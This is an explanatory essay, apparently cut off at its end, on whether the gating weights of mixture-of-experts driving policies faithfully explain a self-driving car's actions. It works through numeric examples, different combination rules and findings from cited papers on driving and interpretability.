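# Do the weights of its candidate policies explain why a learned driving policy acted as it did?

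## What a list of policy weights claims to explain

A self-driving car brakes, and its dashboard reads "cruise 45%, follow 40%, stop 15%". The percentages are the weights, at the moment of braking, of three driving policies in the car's software: keep up speed on a clear road, keep a distance from the vehicle in front, and come to a halt. A passenger would probably take these weights as the reason why the car braked. Whether they are depends on how the software uses them and what the passenger means by "why".

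The software is a learned driving policy. In robotics, a policy is a rule that takes in a situation and returns an action. For a car, the situation is what the cameras and other sensors pick up, usually along with the current speed and a route command such as "left at the next junction". The action is a steering, throttle or brake command, or a short planned path for a simpler controller to follow. A learned policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values that are set by training rather than by hand.

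*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the main ways of training a learned driving policy. In imitation learning, developers record an expert driver and, in the simplest version, adjust the network until its commands come close to the expert's in the same scenes. This takes few resources and works well for simple driving, but less well in complex traffic. In reinforcement learning, the car, often a simulated one, has no expert to copy. It tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward *k* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*k*, with 0 < γ ≤ 1. Developers write what they want into the reward, for instance arriving on time without hitting anything. Neither method involves reasons. An imitating network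 ends up braking in scenes like those where the expert braked, and a rewarded one in scenes where braking led to higher reward, but training leaves no statement of what in the scene led to the braking.

Atakishiyev and colleagues explain that older driving systems keep perception, planning and control in separate modules, so an engineer can trace an error to one of them, while a network that runs from sensors straight to commands has no such divisions. Some learned policies restore some division by holding several candidate policies, each of which proposes an action for the current scene. Another part of the network, the gate, uses the same scene to give each candidate a weight. (Engineers also call a network's trained values "weights", but those are different.) The weights add up to 100%, and the gate sets them afresh at every moment. The controller blends the proposals in those proportions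 or, in some designs, follows only the candidate with the highest weight. Technical papers call the candidates experts, the gate sometimes a router, and the whole arrangement a mixture of experts. *Learning Situational Driving* (Ohn-Bar, Prakash and colleagues, 2020) credited a model of this kind with "some interpretability", because people can inspect its situation-specific predictions while it drives. That is a more modest claim than people might make after seeing a list of weights on a dashboard.

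### Three questions about one braking car

Someone who asks why the car braked could be after any of these:

- Which candidate policies shaped this action?
- Why did the gate weight them that way?
- What would have made the car act otherwise?

The list directly addresses which candidates shaped the action, but even there it is incomplete because it omits what each candidate proposed. A hard brake at 15% can outweigh a light throttle at 45%, so a car can brake even when "cruise" tops the list. In another scene, the car could accelerate with the same three percentages. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a similar complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier relied on. In her example, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so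 a viewer learns which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

The list does not explain why the gate assigned those weights. Two cars could have identical lists even if one car's gate responded to a pedestrian at the kerb and the other's responded to a wet patch of road, because wet patches happened to go along with braking in the training data. The percentages can't distinguish these cases because they are only the gate's output, and the cars differ in the gate's input and how the gate processed it.

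A list of policy weights comes from a single run, so it doesn't show what would have made the car act differently. Finding that out requires changing something and running the model again. Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which researchers removed a pedestrian from a traffic scene and the driving model's output changed from "Stop" to "Go", which shows that the stop depended on the pedestrian. A reader can't predict such a result from the original weights, because removing the pedestrian may change both the gate's weights and the candidates' proposals, which also depend on the scene. But the experiment doesn't show whether the pedestrian affected the output through the gate or through one of the candidates.

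*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) classes some questions people ask a car as causal ("why did you do X?", "why did you not do Y?" and "what would you do if Z?") and "what are you doing?" as non-causal. A list of policy weights doesn't fit neatly into either class. The weights are among the causes of the command, so the list does more than describe the car's behaviour. But it comes closer to answering "what are you doing?" about the inside of the controller, and readers tend to supply the rest of the explanation themselves.

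### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation of a model faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The two are easy to confuse, but an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Their example is a text generator that learned from human-written explanations. It will produce the sort of thing a person would say about the decision, with no guarantee that the model reached its decision that way. They think the worst case may be a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

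"Cruise 45%, follow 40%, stop 15%" scores high on plausibility. The words are familiar and the percentages look like measurements. None of this is evidence of faithfulness, and asking passengers will not produce any. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it, because sensible-looking highlights would tell them when to trust the model, and every single highlight would still misreport what the model relied on. Human judgement, they argue, measures only plausibility: people who could see that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. (This counts against asking people for their opinion. It does not count against letting them run experiments on the model.)

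A reason can also fit an action perfectly and have played no part in producing it. That is a rationalisation. The philosopher Donald Davidson made the point about people: someone can have a reason for an action and perform the action, and yet, in a passage that Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes, "this reason not be the reason why he did it". Davidson concluded that the missing ingredient is causation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* puts his view, we have many reasons for acting as we did and only one of them is the reason we acted. (Confusingly, Davidson's own verb "rationalize" means explaining an action by the agent's reasons, with no hint of a cover story.)

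The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the government may have acted because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Similarly, a car may brake as a child steps off the kerb. The child is a good reason to brake, but if the gate responded to the shadow of a bus shelter, the child is not why the car braked, and the car may not brake for the next child.

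In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) conclude from many findings that people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible, without noticing that they do so, and that even their correct accounts are right only incidentally. In one experiment they review, people with a fear of snakes heard what they took to be their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when a slide announced an electric shock and stayed level at pictures of snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds had nothing to do with their hearts, yet when asked directly how frightened of snakes they were, they gave no sign of any change. A weight from a car's controller is a reading of a real quantity, unlike human introspection on this view. But people can make the same mistake when they interpret the weight, if they see "stop 15%",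 look at the road, and add "because of the child".

A list of policy weights can faithfully show how the candidate policies were combined without explaining why the gate gave them those weights. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, described this problem in two-stage text classifiers. A selector picks some words out of a document, and a predictor labels the document from those words alone. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor saw nothing else. But the selector reads the whole document, so it can in effect choose the label based on one phrase and then pass on a different phrase that leads the predictor to the same label. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. A gate is well placed to be one because it takes in the whole scene, and it could select braking first and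 then set whatever weights produce it.

They also tested whether the selection alone carries information about the decision, by hiding the words and having a new classifier predict the original model's decision from the pattern of selected positions. For one widely used model, the classifier was about 69% accurate on film reviews, where chance is 50%. On another dataset it barely beat chance (33.45% against 33.33%). They note that nothing in the design prevents the predictor from exploiting the pattern, though the results don't prove that it does. We therefore can't infer why the model made a decision just from knowing exactly what was selected.

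Faithfulness can also be a matter of degree. In their earlier paper, Jacovi and Goldberg argue for grading it by model, task and region of the input. A weight list might describe the controller well on an empty motorway, where one candidate has nearly all the weight, but badly at a crowded junction.

### Weights the car uses and weights fitted afterwards

The same on-screen list of policy weights can be produced in two ways. In a mixture of experts that blends its candidate policies, the weights are the numbers by which the controller multiplied the policies' proposals. But a developer can also take a driving network with no candidate policies inside it, record what it does, fit a second model that reproduces its actions as a weighted blend of cruising, following and stopping, and display the second model's weights in the same format.

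Disabling a candidate shows the difference. Removing "stop" from the mixture changes how the car drives wherever "stop" contributed, whereas removing it from the second model has no effect on the car, which never used it. Fitted weights are also less tightly determined than computed ones. Three weights fitted to a single braking value have to satisfy only two equations (the blend must equal the braking value, and the weights must add up to one), so in general a range of lists fits equally well. Fitting over many scenes narrows the range, but the choice of list then depends partly on the fitting method and not at all on the car's own computation.

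Rudin objects to explanations of this second sort in general. If the second model matched the first completely, nobody would need the first. Since it does not, some of its explanations are wrong, and a user cannot tell which. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. Even when the two models' outputs agree almost perfectly, the explanation may be wrong, because the models may use different inputs. Her main case is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She would rather call such fitted models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

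She proposes building models that are interpretable by construction, simple enough to serve as their own explanations. For reoffending, she cites a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes and predicts as well as COMPAS. Her evidence is strongest for tables with meaningful columns. She grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images, which make up most of a driving policy's input, but holds that designers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must itself be checked.

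Computed weights partly meet Rudin's demand because, unlike fitted weights, they are part of the calculation itself. But the gate that produces them and the candid

policies they weight are still neural networks that nobody can understand by inspection.

### Who needs which answer

Engineers first ask which candidates shaped the action. When a car fails to brake, either the gate gave "stop" too little weight, or "stop" had plenty of weight but proposed too little braking. These faults need different repairs, and an engineer can use the computed weights and the candidates' proposals to decide where to look. To repair a faulty gate, the engineer then needs to know why it set those weights.

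A safety driver, the person in the seat who must take over when the system fails, has a few seconds and wants to know what the car will do next, such as whether it will stop if a cyclist pulls out. This is a question about what would make the car act differently. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a test in which security researchers put a small black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the sign as 85 and accelerated. They suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" could have prompted someone on board to step in. A policy weight such as "Cruise 90%" would not have, because a safety driver would expect to see it on any clear road.

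Both surveys illustrate crash investigation with the Molly problem, in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl named Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. Atakishiyev and colleagues think that only an accurate log of actions and explanations could help to establish the cause. Suppose the log gives "stop" a weight of 15% one second before impact. An investigator still has to find out why the weight was only 15%, whether Molly affected the gate at all, and whether the car would have stopped if she had stepped out a second earlier or in better light. Blame will depend on those answers, which the logged percentages don't contain. If the percentages came from a second model fitted afterwards, they don't even record what happened inside the car.

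## How candidate policies and weights become an action

Controllers differ in the rule they use to combine the weights with the candidate policies' proposals into an action. The model that Ohn-Bar and colleagues built in 2020 is a good main example because they published its formula and, for two moments of driving, the numbers that went into the action. It drives in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At each moment, it takes in one image from a front camera, the car's speed and a route command (left, right, straight or follow the road). It then sends two numbers between −1 and +1 directly to the simulated car, one ranging from full brake to full throttle and the other setting the steering.

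### The formula of the 2020 model

Ohn-Bar and colleagues write their policy like this:

π(*a* | *o*, *c*) = Σₖ αₖ(*o*, *c*) πₖ(*a* | *o*, *c*) + Ψ[*q*(*I*), *v*, *c*]

Here *a* is an action, *o* is the observation (the image *I* and the speed *v*) and *c* is the route command. Each candidate policy πₖ is a Gaussian, a bell curve over possible actions, centred on the action it proposes. A neural network sets the centre and width for each scene. The gate gives each candidate its weight, αₖ. The last term, the context term, bypasses the candidates. A separate network compresses the image into a code of 128 numbers, *q*(*I*), and the matrix Ψ turns the code, the speed and the command into one adjustment to the throttle or brake and one to the steering.

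The formula can't be evaluated as written because it adds two different kinds of quantity. For any particular action, the weighted sum of bell curves gives a probability density, a single number for how likely that action is. The context term is a pair of control values.

*Supplementary Material for Learning Situational Driving* (Ohn-Bar, Prakash and colleagues, 2020) gives the final action as the mixture's output plus the context term's output, where every quantity is a pair of control values. In both scenes, multiplying each candidate's printed output by its printed weight and adding the results gives the mixture's printed output, to within rounding. So the car acts on a weighted average of the candidates' proposals (presumably the centres of their curves) plus the context adjustment, and the widths of the curves are not used in the calculation.

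The supplement also shows that each candidate has two weights, one for throttle and brake and one for steering, which the formula doesn't show. The two can be very different. In a left turn, one of the model's five candidates had 70% of the throttle weight and, to three decimals, none of the steering weight. Another had 82% of the steering weight and 0.3% of the throttle weight. A dashboard that listed only one weight per candidate would have to drop one set or merge the two into percentages that the model didn't use in its calculation.

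### Three training steps

Ohn-Bar and colleagues first trained the candidates and the gate together by imitation, on about 50 hours of demonstrations. For each recorded action *a*, the main quantity that training reduces is

−log Σₖ αₖ(*o*, *c*) πₖ(*a* | *o*, *c*)

This is small when some candidate with a substantial weight has its curve high at the action that the demonstrator took. The other candidates can be far off at little cost, so they are free to specialise, and nobody tells them in what. (Two further terms reward the network for predicting the car's speed and for reconstructing the image, which helps it to learn generally useful features.)

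The network behind the context term was trained next. It learned to compress camera images into a code and rebuild them from it, without seeing any driving actions. It was meant to provide information that did not share the candidates' training and might compensate for their mistakes. The network outputs a distribution over codes, and the model samples one from it during driving. The same scene can therefore produce slightly different context terms, even with identical weights and proposals.

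In the last step, Ohn-Bar and colleagues trained the model on reward as it drove in the simulator. They froze almost all of the model and retrained only the matrix Ψ and the layer that sets the weights. They used an evolution strategy, which tries several variants of the adjustable values, scores a drive with each, and shifts towards the variants that scored well. They ran 1,000 generations of eight variants each. The reward counted metres gained towards the destination and subtracted 100 for a collision, 10 for running a red light and 0.05 for each moment the car was within a metre of a pedestrian or vehicle ahead. It also penalised steering that did not fit the route command, because the car could otherwise learn to wobble from side to side in its lane.

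A weight means something different at each stage. During imitation, αₖ is a probability. For example, "stop 15%" means that in scenes like this one, about 15% of the demonstrator's actions should fall under the stop curve. During driving, the same number is the candidate's share in an average. After the reward step, it is a value that made the car score well in combination with the context term Ψ. If the car brakes too weakly at red lights, training can either raise the weight of a braking candidate or leave the weights alone and increase the braking that comes from Ψ. The car earns the same reward either way, so training doesn't determine how much of the braking will appear in the list of candidates and weights.

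The model did well for its time. In a town that it had not seen in training, with moving cars and pedestrians, a version with one policy completed 75% of its routes, a version with three candidates 94%, and the refined version 98%. Using five or eight candidates instead of three gave 93%. But that benchmark counted a route as completed even if the car hit something on the way, and it reported the best of five runs. On a stricter one, which ends the drive at any collision, the model managed 27% in the densest traffic in the new town, and 30% after refinement. (The program that had supplied the demonstrations managed only 41%, partly because other cars blocked junctions or drove into it.)

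None of these figures is evidence about whether the weights explain the driving. In the main paper, Ohn-Bar and colleagues plot how often each candidate brakes and accelerates, but they do not test their claim of "some interpretability". The supplement comes closer to a test by printing the numbers for two scenes, but the researchers did not remove or change anything in those scenes to see whether the car would act differently.

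### A worked example

The braking car with "cruise 45%, follow 40%, stop 15%" can run on the same arithmetic. Take only the control that goes from −1 (full brake) to +1 (full throttle). Suppose cruise and follow both propose +0.3 and stop proposes −0.9:

0.45 × 0.3 + 0.40 × 0.3 + 0.15 × (−0.9) = 0.135 + 0.12 − 0.135 = +0.12

The weighted blend of the listed policies would, on its own, apply gentle throttle. If the context term is −0.20, the action becomes −0.08 and the car brakes. A passenger who attributes the braking to "stop 15%" has identified a real influence, but it is too weak to make the car brake without the context term, which isn't on the list.

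We can measure how much each candidate mattered by removing it and scaling up the remaining weights so that they again add up to one:

| Removed | Blend without it | Change in the blend |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise (45%) | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Follow (40%) | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Stop (15%) | +0.30 | +0.18 |

Stop has the smallest weight but the largest effect. With the context term added back, removing stop is the only one of these changes that turns braking into throttle (+0.10).

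The reason is visible in the general expression. If a candidate has weight *w* and proposes *p*, and the full blend is *b*, then removing it changes the blend by

*w* / (1 − *w*) × (*b* − *p*)

So the effect of removing a candidate depends on both its weight and how far its proposal lies from the blend. Stop has a small weight but sits 1.02 away from the blend, while cruise and follow are only 0.18 away. Cruise and follow can also replace each other. When cruise is removed, most of its weight passes to follow, which proposes the same thing. Removing both lowers the blend by 1.02, from +0.12 to −0.90, although the drops from removing each one alone add up to only 0.27. Testing candidates one at a time would therefore make each of them look dispensable.

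The ranking depends partly on how the tester removes a candidate. If the tester leaves the other weights unchanged instead of scaling them up, removing stop raises the blend by 0.135 and removing cruise lowers it by 0.135, so the two tie. Neither method is correct in general, because the controller was never built to run with a candidate missing. Anyone who reports that a policy "contributed most" should say what replaced it in the comparison. The context term should be tested the same way. Removing it here changes the action by 0.20, more than removing any single candidate does.

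These proposals are invented, but the red-light scene in the supplement has much the same shape. The throttle and brake figures that Ohn-Bar and colleagues give there, with the products worked out, are:

| Candidate | Proposal | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.615 | 0.134 | −0.082 |
| 2 | −0.295 | 0.246 | −0.073 |
| 3 | −1.000 | 0.210 | −0.210 |
| 4 | +0.780 | 0.402 | +0.314 |
| 5 | +0.666 | 0.008 | +0.005 |

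The products add up to −0.046, and the context term adds −0.018, so the car brakes very lightly, at −0.064. The candidate policy with the largest weight, 40%, would accelerate strongly at a red light.

The context term supplies a bit over a quarter of the braking in this scene, but unlike in the invented example, it doesn't decide between braking and throttle, because the candidates' blend is already negative. If we remove any one of the three braking candidates, scale up the remaining weights and leave the context term unchanged, the printed figures give slight or moderate throttle: +0.02 without candidate 1 or candidate 2, and +0.19 without candidate 3. The car therefore needed all three candidates to brake, and their weights were 13%, 25% and 21%. This arithmetic shows that the largest weight and the action can disagree in the real model, but not how often they do, because it covers a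 single frame that the authors chose as an illustration.

### Actions that no candidate proposed

In the worked example, two candidates output moderate throttle and one output hard braking. The blended action, +0.12, fell in between and matched none of them. Blending may be harmless for throttle, since slowing down a little is often a sensible response to a small chance of having to stop, but it can be dangerous for steering. If one candidate would pass an obstacle on the left and another would pass it on the right, an even blend steers the car straight at it.

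Engineers call this mode averaging, and avoiding it is one reason to use several candidates. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an unprotected turn, where a car may reasonably wait, creep forward or go, and a network trained to output a single path can end up averaging these options. The imitation step in the 2020 model keeps the options separate because each candidate has its own bell curve, but averaging the proposals at driving time merges them again. A gate can limit this by giving nearly all the weight to one candidate when the proposals conflict, though it did not do so in the red-light case above.

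### The same list under other rules

The trained candidates and the gate do not dictate how the controller must use them. This table applies other rules to the three policies of the worked example, leaving out the context term and taking each proposal to be the centre of the candidate's curve:

| Rule | Command | Meaning of "stop 15%" |
|---|---|---|
| Blend the proposals | +0.12 | Stop's share in an average |
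| Follow the largest weight | +0.3 | No effect, because another weight is larger |
| Draw one candidate at random | +0.3 or −0.9 | The chance that stop sets the command |
| Keep the top two and blend them | +0.3 | No effect, because stop is dropped first |
| Blend hidden features, then decode | Unknown from the list | A multiplier on stop's internal features |
| Blend network parameters | Unknown from the list | A multiplier on a set of parameter values |

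**Taking the most probable action** can differ from following the largest weight. The planner in *Learning Multiple Probabilistic Decisions from Latent World Model in Autonomous Driving* (2024) follows the largest weight by finding the Gaussian with the highest probability and acting on its mean. The single most probable action is the highest point of the combined curve, which also depends on the widths, because the height of a bell curve is proportional to its weight divided by its width. Suppose the throttle distributions for cruise and follow each have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the one for stop has a standard deviation of 0.05. Cruise and follow share a centre, so their combined height is proportional to 0.85 / 0.4, or about 2.1. Stop's height is proportional to 0.15 / 0.05, or 3. The most probable action is then to brake hard, although stop has a weight of only 15%. A reader couldn't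 predict this from the list, because it doesn't include the widths.

When the car follows the policy with the largest weight, similar policies can split the weight between them, as similar candidates split the vote in an election. Suppose the weights are 33% for cruise, 33% for follow and 34% for stop. The car brakes hard, even though two thirds of the weight is on policies that would keep driving. If the developers had trained a single "keep going" policy instead of two similar ones, it would have had 66% and the car would have continued. Whether a given percentage is enough to determine the action under this rule therefore depends on how finely the designers or the training divided up the alternatives.

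**Sampling** treats the weights as chances. VADv2, a planner mentioned in the survey of planning methods, represents its plan as a probability distribution over actions. If a controller draws from such a distribution, the weights describe what the car would do over many repetitions of a scene. They can't explain the one action the car took, because the same weights can lead to braking on one draw and throttle on the next. To explain that action, a log has to include the draw. How often the controller draws also matters. With a 15% chance of "stop" and ten independent draws a second, the car has about an 80% chance of braking hard at least once in that second, which few people would guess from the 15% weight.

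A planner can also use the whole distribution instead of averaging it or sampling from it. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) describes a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the car carries out a given sequence of actions. This one predicts several possible futures and gives each a probability, so the weights belong to futures rather than to policies. The same trained model can lead to different decisions depending on whether the planner uses only the average future or all of them. Suppose a lane change has a 95% chance of ending in a clear gap and a 5% chance of ending in a collision. The average of these futures may look fine, but a planner that adds up the risk of collision and has a limit of 1% will reject the lane change because of the future with the smallest weight.

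*GEMINUS* (Wan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) **chooses one candidate outright** to avoid mode averaging. Its controller has five specialised candidates, for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs, and a sixth, the Global Expert, trained on all the data. The gate scores only the five specialists, and normally the one with the highest score drives. In one red-light scene the gate picked the traffic-sign specialist, which stopped, while several of the others would have driven through the junction. If the controller had blended the candidates, those others would have pulled the car forward in proportion to their weights.

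But the controller first checks how undecided the gate is. It computes the entropy of the scores and divides by the largest possible value:

*U* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *N*

*U* is 0 when one specialist has all the probability and 1 when all *N* are equal. When *U* is 0.5 or above, the Global Expert drives instead of a specialist. The dashboard's example weights of 45%, 40% and 15% give a *U* of about 0.92, so under this rule none of the three listed policies would be driving. With 85%, 10% and 5%, *U* would be about 0.47 and cruise would drive. The Global Expert took over in only 6.3% of cases on the validation recordings, but by design these were the scenes where the gate was least sure, and a passenger is probably more likely to ask for an explanation in those.

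Choosing a single candidate did not improve the driving by itself. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes, a plain version that chose one of five candidates had a driving score of 59.2, slightly below the 60.7 of a single network. Training the gate on labelled scenarios raised the score to 62.4, and adding the uncertainty check with the Global Expert raised it to 65.4. This last addition, which doesn't appear among the candidates' scores, accounts for about half of the improvement over the plain version.

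**Keeping the top few** is a compromise. The planner in *D³-MoE* (2026) converts the gate's scores to probabilities and activates only the *k* most probable candidates. The gate also computes any displayed weight below the cut-off, but the controller discards it. A small change in the scene could still lift a discarded candidate over the cut-off, and the action would then jump. In the worked example with the top two kept, stop has no effect as long as its weight is the smallest of the three, as it is at 15%. The command is still +0.3 when stop is at 33% and the others are at 33.5% each. It changes to about −0.3 when stop is at 34%, cruise at 33.5% and follow at 32.5%.

 

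A policy can determine which experts to use separately from how much each one contributes. *Expertise need not monopolize* (2025), which studies robot arms rather than cars, uses one component to select the experts and another to adjust how much each selected expert counts. Showing only the selection scores would then leave out part of the weights actually applied. Selection is also used outside simulators. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) mentions a planner for public roads that selects from a distribution of expert trajectories.

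### Mixing before there are any actions

Under all the rules so far, each candidate has its own proposal that an engineer can read. *Robust RL with LLM-Driven Data Synthesis and Policy Adaptation for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a "mixture of policies", which combines the policies before any of them proposes an action. The car's input is a table that lists the position and velocity of up to 15 vehicles. Each policy turns each vehicle's row into hidden features, which are numbers inside the network with no assigned meaning. For each vehicle, the gate gives every policy a weight and adds up the policies' features in those proportions. A shared network, the decoder, then turns the mixed features into one of five actions: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down or carry on.

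They use two policies, one learned from the recorded driving decisions of GPT-3.5, a language model, and the other from later practice in the simulator. For each vehicle, they plot the gate's weights as each policy's "contribution" to the final action. The policy learned from GPT-3.5 has most of the weight for distant vehicles, which they take as a sign that its knowledge helps with the overall traffic situation.

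The weights alone don't show how much each policy influenced the action. If a decoder based its choice on one feature and ignored another, a policy with 10% of the weight that wrote to the first feature would determine the action, even if a policy with 90% wrote only to the second. A real decoder is less extreme, but it is a transformer, a network that processes the vehicles' features jointly and non-linearly, so a policy that contributes 90% of the features need not have close to 90% of the influence on the action. The decoder might also make little use of the distant vehicles, and their weights would then hardly affect the action. Training in the simulator also adjusts the decoder, so the same features from the frozen GPT-3.5 policy can lead to a different action afterwards.

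Wu and colleagues compare their method with a simple alternative that merges finished actions using fixed weights. They point out that their own weights adapt to the scene and can differ between vehicles. These are advantages for driving, and a list of weights for each vehicle contains more detail than a single list. But because the method mixes the policies' features before decoding them into an action, it doesn't directly show what each policy proposed. An engineer could feed one policy's features to the decoder alone, but that would show how the decoder handles an input that may have been rare in training.

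Wang, Poorsartep and Esfandiari (2026), in *DeltaForge*, mix the networks themselves. They start from several copies of one driving model, each retrained for a different domain, such as Chinese cities, Japanese cities, forest trails or European motorways with trucks. For each copy they take the difference between its parameters and those of the original, and compress it into a small matrix, *C*ᵢ. A gate looks at a short clip of driving and sets the weights *w*ᵢ, and the parameters for each mixed layer become

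*W* = *W*₀ + *U* (Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*C*ᵢ) *V*ᵀ

where *W*₀ is the original layer and *U* and *V* are matrices that all the domains share. The resulting network runs as a single model. At no point do the separate domain models produce paths for the controller to compare or combine.

An engineer could still run each domain model alone and look at its path, but averaging those paths would not in general reproduce the car's path. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. In one domain model *a* is 2 and *b* is 0, and in the other *a* is 0 and *b* is 2, so each alone always outputs zero. Averaging their parameters makes *a* and *b* both 1, so the mixed network outputs its input unchanged. The same thing can happen on a larger scale in real networks, which have many such layers in a row.

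Wang and colleagues use two gates, one for the part of the model that interprets the scene and one for the part that generates the path. The scene gate ranked the matching domain first in 97% of clips. The path gate did so in only 40%, and they conclude that the path-generating experts are interchangeable. As in the cruise-and-follow example, if several experts would serve equally well, a reader learns little about what the path depended on from knowing which one ranked first. Keeping one expert or two made almost no difference to the average error (1.016 m against 1.017 m, counting the best of six sampled paths over five seconds), even though the two settings produce different lists of experts. These errors were measured against recorded drives, so they don't show how either version would perform when the car's own actions change what happens next.

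The gates also set their weights only once per clip, and the model then plans 64 steps ahead, a little over six seconds. If the planned path holds its speed for three seconds and then slows down, the weights can't explain why the braking starts when it does, because they are the same throughout. Wang and colleagues tried finer weights. Setting them separately for each layer raised the average error by 14%, and setting them separately for each piece of the input raised it by 8%.

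### After the weights have acted

In many cars the weighted policies output a path, and further software has to turn it into pedal and steering commands. The planner of Wan and colleagues produces four waypoints, half a second apart, and passes them to a PID controller, a standard device that corrects the gap between a desired value and the actual one. The controller adds up three terms, based on the present gap, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. If the waypoints lie 4 m apart, the path implies a speed of 8 m/s. Given the same path and weights, a car already doing 10 m/s will tend to brake, and a car doing 6 m/s will tend to accelerate. The accumulated term also makes the command depend on the last few seconds, which a list of the current candidates and weights can't show. Wan and colleagues took their PID controller's settings from an earlier driving system,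 so neither the candidates nor the gate learned how it brakes.

A later stage can also replace the selected path. *V2X-WAM* (2026), a driving model that uses information shared between vehicles, predicts several possible paths in parallel and selects one as an intermediate proposal. Further processing then produces the final plan, so the weights at the moment of selection would describe a path that the car may not follow.

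Safety software can intervene more drastically. A collision check compares the planned path with where other road users are likely to be, and rejects it if they come too close. The controller might then use the path with the second-largest weight, or a prepared stop. Automatic emergency braking may work independently of the plan, applying the brakes when its own sensors detect an imminent crash. If it does so while the blend in the worked example is +0.12, the command changes to −1, but the dashboard still shows "cruise 45%, follow 40%, stop 15%". Removing any one of the three policies at that moment would not change how hard the car brakes. To find out which stage was responsible, an investigator needs a log of the command as it entered and left each one.

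## What the candidate policies stand for

"Stop 15%" is informative only if the candidate policy called "stop" stops the car. The calculation that turns weights into an action doesn't use the candidates' names, and in many trained systems the candidates are only numbered. Someone has to name them, and a reader needs to know how they chose the names.

### Where the names come from

One way to name the candidate policies is to train them without names and then look at what they do. For example, a reader of Ohn-Bar and colleagues' histograms of braking and accelerating might call the candidate that brakes most often "stop".

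A name of this kind summarises a candidate's past outputs, so it depends on which scenes are included. Where a candidate had almost no weight, the imitation step barely affected its proposals, so they could be almost anything. A histogram over all scenes counts these proposals along with the ones that influenced the car's motion. It also can't show what a candidate brakes for. Three candidates braked in the red-light scene of the last section, and the name "stop" would fit all of them, whatever each was braking for.

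Developers can instead choose the names before training. They sort the recordings into types, such as merging and overtaking, train one candidate on each type, and train the gate to recognise the type.

An engineer can also write the candidate by hand. If the code for "follow" keeps a two-second gap to the car in front, the name describes the code and nobody needs a histogram to check it. But hand-written candidates usually drive worse. In *Safe Real-World Autonomous Driving by Learning to Predict and Plan*, Pini, Perone and colleagues (2022) simulated a learned planner with a hand-written fallback that took over whenever the learned plan failed a safety check. The fallback cut contacts with other road users and obstacles from 71 to 42 per 1,000 miles, but excessive braking rose from 45 to 284 events, and cases where the car fell well behind the recorded driver rose from 85 to 737.

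### The same driving, divided differently

Training without labels rewards a model for its driving, and many different sets of candidates can produce the same driving. The simplest difference between these sets is numbering. If developers retrain a model from another random start, the candidate that brakes may be number 4 instead of number 1. This does no harm on one car, but it prevents anyone from comparing the lists of two software versions number by number.

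Splitting a candidate is more of a problem. Suppose that, in the worked example, training had produced two identical copies of cruise and that the gate shared cruise's weight between them:

| Candidate | Proposal | One cruise policy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | +0.3 | 45% | 22.5% + 22.5% |
| Follow | +0.3 | 40% | 40% |
| Stop | −0.9 | 15% | 15% |
| **Blended action** | | **+0.12** | **+0.12** |

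The car drives the same way as before, but "follow" now ranks first. The copies could also split the weight 44% and 1%, or split it differently in every scene. Removing candidates one at a time, as in the last section, doesn't fix this. Removing the single cruise policy lowers the blend by 0.15, while removing one of the copies lowers it by only 0.05.

The alternatives don't have to be copies. Replace stop with a policy called "slow", whose proposal always lies halfway between those of cruise and stop (here, −0.3). Give it twice the weight that stop had, and take the extra weight from cruise:

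0.30 × 0.3 + 0.40 × 0.3 + 0.30 × (−0.3) = +0.12

The two controllers give the same command in every scene where cruise has at least as much weight as stop. One car's dashboard shows "stop 15%", while the other car, which has no stop policy, shows "slow 30%" and drives identically.

Training on the whole distribution of actions, as in the 2020 model's imitation step, rules out some of these alternatives. "Slow" would put a bell curve around a gentle brake that the demonstrators may never have used, and training would penalise that. Identical copies are still possible, because two half-weight copies of a curve add up to the original curve. Candidates can also swap roles between scenes. Candidate 1 could brake at red lights and cruise on motorways while candidate 2 did the reverse, and in each scene the mixture would be the same as in a model with fixed roles. Neural networks tend to produce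 similar outputs for similar scenes, which probably discourages swaps within one kind of road, but the training objective doesn't rule them out.

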